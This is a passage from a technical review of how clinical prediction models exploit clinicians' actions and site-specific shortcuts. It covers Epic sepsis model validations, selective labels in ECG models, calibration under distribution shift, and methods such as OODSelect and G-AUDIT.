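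Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could perform using only such records of care. They used administrative data and the charges from the first day in hospital for about 42.9 million hospitalisations, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. Their models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89. Yang, Jiao and colleagues note that the models performed nearly as well as published models with access to the full record. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected something about the patient that the staff have not noticed. The comparison doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on care activity, because a patient's laboratory results and a doctor's response to them contain much of the same information.

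### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, a health record software company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The first version was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

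*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified 183 septic patients (7% of all those with sepsis) whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

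Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms. With a higher threshold, the model would also miss more cases, and its AUROC would not change. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which matters more. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise about when sepsis begins. If the recorded onset time is too late, a test can include scores that the model produced after treatment had started.

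Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this directly with 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first sign of a treatment plan, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. 85% of the septic patients had such an order before they met the sepsis criteria.

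| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, the 5% in the last row is what doctors would get by picking patients at random. When the researchers used one type of order at a time as the cut-off, blood cultures lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53, and fluids the least, to 0.61. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so this result is consistent with the model depending on their suspicion.

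But the model also had less data before treatment. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, so more than half of that loss could come from having to predict earlier. Even the comparison model may have used some clinical judgement, because nurses record vital signs more often when they are worried about a patient.

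### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system adjusts it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using data collected after the model went live. They measured AUROC up to the time a patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, and again up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if that came sooner. The last column in this table uses a threshold that catches 60% of septic patients before they meet the definition.

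| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before first order | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

When the model flagged a septic patient before the first order, the median lead was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, both for predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria and for those made before the first order. This comparison is fairer than comparing the new results with the 0.47 from Michigan, because Kamran and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis.

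The reason the new version does better is less clear. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as a predictor contributed to the first version's poor results, and they write that the update addressed earlier concerns about its method. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists medications and procedures among the new version's inputs, so the new version can still use clinicians' treatment decisions. Training on local patients probably also helped.

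The four health systems were already using the model's alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later form part of the label. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in how often patients met the sepsis definition after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or before the first intravenous antibiotic.

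False alarms remain a problem in both studies. At the four health systems, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours.

### How an earlier cut-off changes the patients

When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of a model's alarms are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had only lost the information in the lactate order, both measures should have fallen.

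A likely explanation is that the cut-off changed which patients were included in the evaluation. Suppose that doctors order lactate for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, including all 300 who have sepsis. Before any order, a model flags 180 of the septic patients, 280 of the other 700 whose lactate will be measured, and 450 of the 9,000 whose lactate will not. Over all 10,000 patients, its AUROC is 0.76 and 20% of its alarms are correct. If the evaluation includes only the 1,000 patients with a lactate order, the AUROC is 0.60 and 39% of the alarms are correct, although the model's predictions are the same. AUROC falls because the patients who were easy to recognise as not having sepsis are excluded, and precision rises because sepsis is more common among those who remain.

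Another of Dutta and colleagues' results is consistent with this explanation, although they do not say whether this is what happened. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was also 0.75, even without a cut-off at treatment.

A cut-off can also change how long each patient is scored. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the median septic patient met the criteria after 5 hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. At three scores an hour, that is 15 scores against 258. If the test uses each patient's highest score and counts the whole stay of patients without sepsis, those patients have many more chances to get a high score. A model that produced independent random scores would then have an AUROC of about 0.05 (15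 divided by 273), not 0.5. Real scores change slowly, so the effect would be much smaller, but it could help explain why a model can perform slightly below chance.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues therefore warn against treating the drop in AUROC at a cut-off as a measure of what clinical judgement contributes. A cleaner comparison would keep the same patients and the same time until the outcome, and change only the inputs.

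### Outcomes recorded only for tested patients

Doctors' decisions can also determine which patients have a label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, study it in models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, which means passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, but they do this only for patients they already suspect of having the condition.

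Some forms of the disease are clearly visible on an ECG. Others, such as unstable angina, in which blood flow is reduced without measurable damage to the heart muscle, can occur with a normal one. Doctors find those cases through symptoms and other information that the model never receives. For patients with the same ECG $x$, let $\pi$ be the share with the invisible form, $a$ the chance that doctors test a patient who has it, and $b$ the chance that they test a patient who does not. Among the tested patients, the odds of having the invisible form are

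$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 50 of them have unstable angina. Doctors test 80% of these 50 because of their symptoms, and 4% of the other 950. That gives 78 tested patients, of whom 40 (51%) are ill. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG. Of these, 350 are ill: 300 with a form visible on the ECG and 50 with unstable angina. Doctors test 80% of this group regardless of symptoms, so 35% of the tested patients are ill.

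A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk in that group. But among the untested patients, only 10 of the 922 with a normal ECG are ill (1%), compared with 70 of the 200 with an abnormal one (35%), so the model would rank these two groups in the wrong order.

In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, this reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some cases did not show on the ECG. When 70% of cases did not show on the ECG and testing depended strongly on symptoms, the AUROC among untested patients fell to 0.38, even though the model's probabilities were exactly right for tested patients.

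They then trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. The AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients. Untested patients had no catheterisation results, so the researchers used serious cardiac events and deaths within 30 days as the outcome for them. Because both the outcome and the patients changed, these figures alone do not show that selective testing caused the AUROC to fall below 0.5.

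A second experiment used the same untested patients and outcome, changing only what the models were trained to predict. The models were trained on data from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had imaging of their heart arteries. Among the untested emergency patients, the model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery had an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.310 for the unstable angina model and 0.517 for a model of all forms together. Serious events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable angina scores and 5.7% of the tenth with the highest.

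This fits the proposed mechanism, but there is a simpler explanation for part of it. In the Chongqing data, heart attacks counted as negative examples for the unstable-angina model, so it could have learned that signs of a heart attack make unstable angina less likely. It would then give low scores to the patients in most danger. Comparing patients who had unstable angina only with patients who had no acute heart disease would help to separate the two explanations. The model for heart attacks without the classic ECG pattern is also a partial exception. Schubert and colleagues had expected this type to be harder to see on an ECG, but the model had an AUROC of 0.680.

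### Testing a model at the moment of use

Yang, Jiao and colleagues propose that developers first state when staff will use a model, for which patients, and what it will predict. Developers would then trace where each important input comes from, since a lactate result from routine screening means something different from one that a worried doctor requested. If the model is meant to help before anyone suspects the disease, they would test it on scores from before a recorded sign of suspicion that they chose in advance. They would repeat the test with other plausible signs, because nobody can observe when a doctor first becomes concerned.

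A developer who claims that a model detects a patient's decline before the staff do needs further evidence. Under the framework, reviewers judge whether the patient has already departed from the expected course, seeing the record only as it stood at each time, without the later treatment or outcome. They must also review patients who turn out to be fine. Developers then check how well the model's output matches these judgements, including how many false alarms it raises, and finally whether its alarms come before the sign of suspicion.

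For the woman recovering from surgery, reviewers might find nothing wrong at 08:00 and a clear change at 12:00. The decline became recognisable between those times, and the doctor's first order came at 14:30. An alarm at 13:00 would count as recognising the decline 90 minutes before the order. If developers instead chose the nurse's closer observation at 14:00 as the sign of suspicion, the lead would be an hour. An alarm at 07:00 would count as predicting the decline rather than recognising it, which can still be useful. An alarm at 10:00 could count as either, because the change might or might not have been visible by then.

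Yang, Jiao and colleagues presented the framework as an argument about method and did not apply it to any dataset. Applying it in full could take a lot of work, since clinicians would have to review many records at many points in time, and agreement among them would not prove that they were right. The simpler requirement, to test a model on the information available when staff will use it, takes much less work. Both studies of the updated Epic model did a version of this with ordinary hospital data.

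### When a doctor's order is a fair predictor

One objection is that clinicians' actions are good predictors. An experienced doctor notices how a patient looks and breathes, and much of this enters the record only through what the doctor orders. Leaving out the orders would make many predictions worse.

Models can appropriately rely on clinicians' decisions for some uses. A hospital that wants to predict how many of tonight's sepsis patients will need intensive care can use every order and treatment up to the time the model runs, because all of them will be in the record by then. The model can be useful for planning beds even if it adds nothing to what the doctors already know. It still has to be tested where it will run, since ordering habits differ between hospitals and a new record system can change how orders appear in the data.

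An alert meant to make doctors think of sepsis may be of little use if it relies on their own test orders, even if it detects many cases early. In Kamran and colleagues' data, 78% of septic patients had a lactate order, and at least three quarters of those orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a doctor ordered lactate would have caught at least 58% of septic patients before they met the criteria, compared with 38% for the first Epic model at its usual threshold. The number of false alarms is unknown, and every alarm would go to a doctor who had just ordered the test.

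A model that runs throughout a hospital stay may serve both purposes, so developers should report its performance separately for the periods before and after the first sign of suspicion. The asthma case needs a further check, because a history of asthma is in the record from the start and would pass any test of whether the information is available in time. The danger was that using the model to decide whom to send home would have ended the intensive treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

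## How a change of setting turns reliance into error

At hospital A, the lung sign and the scanner mark each appear in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. Suppose hospital B adopts three finished models from hospital A. Hospital B assigns scanners regardless of how ill patients are, so the mark now appears in half of patients with pneumonia and half of those without it. The lung sign is as informative as before.

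The model that uses only the lung sign keeps its AUROC of 0.80. The model that uses only the mark falls to ½ + ½(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The third model counts both features. Its scores of 2, 1 and 0 now have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 among the sick, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 among the healthy. Its AUROC is

$$0.4(0.5 + 0.4) + 0.5 \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.4) = 0.725$$

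The combined model was the best of the three at hospital A, but at hospital B it is worse than the lung-sign model because it still adds a point for the mark, which is random there. Its probabilities are also wrong. It gives patients with both features a 94% risk, which was correct at hospital A, but only 80% of them are sick at hospital B. It gives everyone with exactly one feature a 50% risk, but at hospital B the true risk is 80% for patients with only the lung sign and 20% for those with only the mark.

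Shuffling the mark among hospital A's patients would have predicted all of this, since shuffling also leaves the mark on half of each group. Permutation importance is therefore a fair estimate of the loss at a hospital where the association disappears, but it underestimates the loss where the association reverses. Suppose that a third hospital uses its portable scanner mainly to screen healthy people, so the mark appears in 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy:

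| AUROC | Hospital A | Hospital B | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sign only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mark only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Both features | 0.896 | 0.725 | 0.50 |

The combined model now gives sick and healthy patients the same scores, even though half of its input is still reliable. Such a reversal occurred with the direction of the X-ray beam in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 data.

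However, the combined model can still outperform the lung-sign model when the association weakens. If the mark becomes less common among the sick and more common among the healthy by the same amount, this holds until the gap between the two groups shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 24. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore lose some accuracy at a new hospital and still be the best one available there.

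### Why a fall in performance does not prove a shortcut

The lung-sign model ignores the mark completely, but it can still do worse at a new hospital:

- **Case mix.** If patients arrive earlier in their illness, the sign may appear in only 60% of the sick, and the AUROC falls to 0.70.
- **Label definitions.** If a hospital records pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions it as possible, a third of the patients recorded as sick may not have it. The sign then appears in 60% of the recorded cases, and the AUROC is again 0.70.
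- **Image quality.** If a quarter of the films are too poor to show the sign, the model finds it in 60% of the sick and 15% of the healthy, for an AUROC of 0.725.
- **Prevalence.** If only 10% of patients have pneumonia, the AUROC stays at 0.80, but the chance that a flagged patient is sick falls from 80% to 31%.

Poor films lower the lung-sign model's AUROC to 0.725, the same as the combined model's at hospital B. Developers can tell these two failures apart by calculating AUROC separately for marked and unmarked patients. Within each group, the combined model's score depends only on the lung sign, so its AUROC is 0.80 at both hospitals. Its loss at hospital B came from how it ranked marked patients against unmarked ones. The lung-sign model with poor films still has an AUROC of 0.725 in each group.

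This comparison is possible only if someone suspected the mark and recorded it. The other causes need different comparisons. For case mix, developers can compare patients of similar age, severity and route of referral at the two hospitals. For labels, the same readers can relabel a sample from each hospital under one definition. For image quality, developers can degrade films from the original hospital to match the new ones and check whether performance falls as much as it did at the new hospital. For prevalence, they can reweight patients to the old prevalence to measure how much of a change in precision comes from prevalence alone.

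Training and testing a model at the new hospital also helps. If it does no better than the imported one, the task may simply be harder there. For example, no rule based on the lung sign could score above 0.70 on earlier, milder cases.

### Calibration can fail while AUROC holds

A change in prevalence can spoil calibration but leave AUROC unchanged, as with the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. At hospital A, the lung-sign model learned to give a pneumonia risk of 80% when the sign is present and 20% when it is absent. In a setting where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the correct figures are 31% and 3%, so a doctor who acted on the model's probabilities would treat far too many people.

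Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, measured ranking and calibration together. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford and tested them on 1,835 from Boston. For fluid around the lungs, AUROC fell from 0.932 to 0.855 for ResNet and from 0.926 to 0.853 for DenseNet. The two networks had almost the same AUROC in Boston, so comparing them shows how much calibration can differ between models that rank cases about equally well.

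Their measure was expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins (15 here) and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of cases in the bin with the condition. The error for fluid was 0.181 for ResNet and 0.100 for DenseNet, which means their probabilities were off by about 18 and 10 percentage points on average. The confidence intervals did not overlap. A hospital that compared the two networks by AUROC would see no difference between them.

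Some of the error in both networks may come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain findings as positive in training and left them out of the Boston test, which would tend to make the predicted risks too high. This labeling can't easily explain the difference between the networks, since both had the same labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair calibration using Stanford data. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's log odds by a constant $T$ chosen to fit held-out films. This preserves the order of the scores and therefore AUROC. The best values of $T$ at Stanford were between 0.75 and 0.82, and dividing by a number below 1 pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. Calibration in Boston barely changed, but the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition, for instance from 0.72 to 0.76 for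 ResNet on fluid. This rise follows from arithmetic, because with a fixed cut-off of 50% the same answers stay wrong, and any $T$ below 1 makes the model more confident in all of them. The failure to improve calibration in Boston is therefore more informative than the rise in confidence, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a major finding.

In the same work, DenseNet detected a collapsed lung better than ResNet at Stanford (AUROC 0.935 against 0.914) but worse in Boston (0.810 against 0.836). Zhang and colleagues suggest that DenseNet had learned a shortcut based on where collapsed lungs tend to appear in the Stanford films. Its heat maps centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident correct detections, and showed the same pattern in all eight confident false alarms. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The Stanford test had only 202 films, and the two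 networks' confidence intervals overlap at both sites, so the ranking may not have reversed.

### A change of record system

A model's setting can change over time within a single hospital. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied 21,877 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Public versions of these records hide the year of care, so most researchers had split patients at random into training and test sets. Nestor and colleagues obtained the years and tested models on patients treated later than those in the training data.

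In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict from the first 24 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in intensive care, and retrained them each year on data from all earlier years. One version used the 181 raw codes. Another used 68 clinical concepts that experts had formed by grouping the codes, so both heart-rate codes became one input.

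| Model | Largest fall in AUROC, raw codes | Largest fall in AUROC, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Recurrent network (GRU-D) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A shortcut is a poor explanation for most of this loss. A fast heart rate presumably meant much the same in 2009 as in 2007, but the model received it under a code with little or no history, while the old code was empty. This resembles films too poor to show the lung sign. Grouping the codes restored most of the signal without any attempt to stop the models from using particular features. With annual retraining on raw codes, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data.

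Testing on randomly mixed years hid much of the problem. The random forest with raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82 on mixed years but averaged 0.76 on future years. With grouped codes, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on mixed years and averaged 0.85 on future years.

Nestor and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Davis and colleagues followed models for kidney injury over nine years as care gradually changed. The models' discrimination changed little, but their calibration got worse, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC could have missed the deterioration.

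### When another hospital's data make a model worse

If a disease is much more common at one hospital than at another, combining their data can create a shortcut that neither dataset contained alone. This happened when Zech and colleagues combined data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, even though training on more hospitals should make a model less dependent on any one of them.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding a second hospital's data to the training set does more harm than good. Using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, they trained one model on films from a single hospital and another on films from that hospital and a second. They tested both models on new films from both hospitals and compared worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (the sick and the healthy at each hospital). Adding the second hospital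 lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included films from that hospital.

In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone (the sick where disease is common and the healthy where it is rare) and fell for the others. This is good evidence that the models relied on which hospital a patient came from. A model that had just started flagging fewer patients would have become less accurate for the sick and more accurate for the healthy at both hospitals.

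It is less clear that the models had become worse at detecting disease. Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, and for pneumonia its median was only 16%. A model that has learned that pneumonia is rare at the second hospital might rank that hospital's patients as well as before and still miss most cases at a fixed threshold. Comparing AUROC within each hospital, and accuracy with a separate threshold for each, would help distinguish poorer detection from a badly chosen threshold. At those two hospitals, the lower predicted risks for the low-prevalence site may even be correctly calibrated. The shortcut becomes more dangerous at a third hospital, where the model has had no data from which to learn the prevalence.

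Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more films. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of films fixed, adding the hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons, up from 43% when the total could grow. For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm when the disease was rarer there than at the first one. Extra data nearly always helped the models detect an enlarged heart, but it often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which was a harder task.

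The researchers then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until prevalence was equal at both. Among the 47 cases in which adding the second hospital's data had done harm, balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45, though only 33 of these then beat the single-hospital model. Among the 61 cases in which adding the data had not done harm, balancing made performance worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

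### Better at home, usually better elsewhere

Despite these failures, models that are more accurate on data from their training source are often more accurate on data from other sources too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several kinds of image, including everyday objects, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. They plotted each model's accuracy on new images from the training source against its accuracy on images from a different source. After a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. For satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models.

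Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". The models kept their accuracy ranking in the new setting, although they were often considerably less accurate there. The pattern held across architectures, training times and amounts of training data. The AUROCs of Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray models showed a similar pattern.

The two-feature example helps explain why this can happen even when models use shortcuts. The combined model is better than the lung-sign model at hospital A, and the order reverses only where the mark's association with pneumonia becomes weak. A straight line is therefore weak evidence that models have avoided shortcuts. It may only mean that most of the features they use, including shortcuts, still predict the outcome in the second setting.

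One of the exceptions was Camelyon17, the only hospital dataset in the work, where the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes from patches of tissue. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a hospital they had not seen. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so unlucky random seeds do not explain it. Strong data augmentation, which alters training images to make a model less sensitive to their appearance, greatly reduced the variation but did not remove it. This fits the evidence on staining and scanner signatures, and it is a good reason not to assume that accuracy at training hospitals and accuracy at new ones are linearly related in pathology.

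### When the background helps

Training a network to use only the diseased part of an image is a natural way to prevent shortcuts, but it can worsen performance on data from new settings. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (Parmar, Saab and colleagues, 2022) tested two such methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Both discouraged reliance on anything outside an outline drawn around the abnormality. On four outside test sets, their AUROC averaged about 7 points and 1 point lower than that of ordinary training, on a 100-point scale.

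The outlines were too narrow. Eye tracking showed that a radiologist looked across much of the lungs, and another radiologist confirmed that the lung edges mattered most. Widening the outlines to include the edges of both lungs improved the weaker method by an average of 6.3 points on outside data, but this only brought it close to ordinary training. With about seven times as many films for training and validation, the two methods using the wider outlines beat ordinary training by an average of 1.35 points.

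That last gain is small and rests on three random seeds per method. Performance on films from the home dataset also fell slightly, from 90.6 with ordinary training to 88.3 and 89.6 with the other two methods, so better transfer can come with some loss there. Because the "background" here was anatomy near the disease, the result supports keeping the edge of the lung in view, but not relying on a scanner's mark.

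### Finding the films on which the ranking reverses

The model that performs best in its original setting can be a poor choice for some groups of patients elsewhere, and average performance can hide this. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that looks for such groups without knowing in advance what the patients have in common.

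The method starts with many models trained on the same home data. For each model $i$ and outside image $j$, let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 if it does not. A vector $s$ marks the chosen images, with $s_j = 1$ for each image kept, and $S$ is the number of images to keep. The model's accuracy on the chosen images is

$$a_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j$$

If $h_i$ is the model's accuracy on new home images, OODSelect searches for the images that make the correlation between home and outside accuracy as low as possible:

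$$\min_{s}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(h),\, \Phi^{-1}(a(s))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, the same stretching transformation that Miller and colleagues used. Tens of thousands of images allow too many possible selections to try them all, so the researchers let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, add a penalty $\lambda(S - \sum_j s_j)^2$ for keeping more or fewer than $S$ images, and adjust the values by gradient descent.

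Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections to distinguish films with any abnormal finding from films with none, then tested them on 71,433 outside films from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. Over all the outside films, the correlation between the models' home and outside accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 films, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better at home tended to do worse on those films.

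The exact strength of the correlation is uncertain. A table in the same work lists it as −0.46 (standard error 0.14) for a subset of that size. It was below −0.9 for subsets of 1,000 to 45,000 films and close to zero at 60,000.

#### Could the selection itself produce the reversal?

The accuracy ranking of two particular models could certainly reverse on a different set of films. Suppose that a strong model classifies 80% of films correctly and a weak one 70%. Both are right on 60% of films, only the strong one on 20%, only the weak one on 10%, and neither on the other 10%. If a researcher leaves out the films that only the strong model gets right, 80% of the films remain, and the weak model is right on 88% of these and the strong one on 75%. This reversal requires neither a shortcut nor a change of hospital, because a researcher could produce it with films from the original hospital.

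Salaudeen and colleagues made this harder by dividing the models. They chose images using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and calculated the reported correlations on the last 20%. A selection that merely exploited the accidental errors of particular models should fail on new ones. They also ran several other checks:

- Random subsets of 55,000 films had a correlation of 0.84, so a smaller sample alone does not produce the reversal.
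- The 55,000 films that models most often got wrong also had a correlation of 0.84. For sets of up to 25,000 difficult films, the correlation ranged from −0.44 to 0.08, and for larger sets it was clearly positive. OODSelect found lower correlations at each of these sizes.
- Choosing the films least similar to the home data, as measured by a general-purpose image model, did not find the same reversals.
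- When the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families, the correlation was weaker but the conclusion was the same.
- Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, was −0.32 for the 55,000 films. The check was less reassuring for one of the two tissue hospitals, where 60,000 selected images had an ordinary correlation of −0.62 but a rank correlation of +0.28.

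These controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the chest X-ray result. Models that perform better in their original setting consistently perform worse on the selected films, including models that were not used to select them. This does not establish that a shortcut causes the reversal. Suppose the models that perform better in their original setting also label films abnormal more readily. They would do better on faint abnormalities and worse on healthy films that look slightly odd. Leaving out the faint abnormalities could then reverse the ranking even if every model used genuine signs of disease. The share of films with no finding was almost the same in the selected subset (39%) as overall (38%), so OODSelect did not simply keep the healthy films, but it could still have left out the films with faint abnormalities and kept those with more obvious ones.

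The main controls vary the models, but the remaining doubt is about the images. One direct test would be to apply the same selection to new films from the home hospitals. If 77% of those films also gave a strongly negative correlation, the change of hospital would not be the cause. Another test would be to use half of the outside films to learn what the selected ones look like, then check whether similar films in the other half show the same reversal.

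One result suggests that the training data matter. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, classified the films without training on this task. Their home and outside accuracies on the selected chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.94, so the selected films do not reverse the ranking of every kind of model. Salaudeen and colleagues rightly warn against calling these models robust, since their training data may have included both sets of films or neither.

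Wrong labels in the training data are another possible contributor. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut for the label. With clean labels, home and outside accuracy rose together. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and let the networks memorise every error, the correlation became negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, in networks that had not completely fitted the noisy labels. Sanyal and colleagues found that neither the shortcut nor the noise reversed the correlation on its own. Labels extracted from radiology reports also contain errors, though probably far fewer, so noise could strengthen the effect of a shortcut in chest X-rays without being the whole explanation.

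Claims about the size of the problem need care. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. Those percentages match the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower in two of the datasets, drawings of objects and chest X-rays. But a correlation of that size is a tendency across many models, and it does not mean that the model with the best average is the worst on those subsets. One version of the paper's abstract says that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging, while Salaudeen and colleagues' NeurIPS version says that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

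A hospital would also need to recognise the affected patients before using the model. In the chest X-rays, a label for certain conditions of the lung's lining appeared on 68% of the selected films and 61% of all films. That difference is too small to identify which patients are at risk, but routine subgroup testing could start with this label.

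## Auditing the data and the model's answers

A hospital that buys a clinical prediction model usually can't inspect its weights, but an auditor can still look for shortcuts without them. The easiest checks need only the development data, so developers can run them before training a model.

### Scoring every recorded attribute

An attribute such as the scanner or the patient's age can act as a shortcut only if it is associated with the label and a model can recognise it in the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) score these two properties separately in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. Their method, G-AUDIT, extends an earlier method for medical images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), to text and tables. The paper was published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, but the scores given here come from the 2025 preprint.

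The first score, utility, is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, its uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Half of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The risk is 80% or 20% depending on whether the film has the scanner mark, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mark's utility is 0.28. Drenkow and colleagues also correct for the number of categories, since an attribute with many values can seem informative by chance.

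The researchers calculate the second score, detectability, by training a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, collecting its predictions $\hat{A}$ for patients outside its training data, and computing $\mathrm{MI}(A;\hat{A})$.

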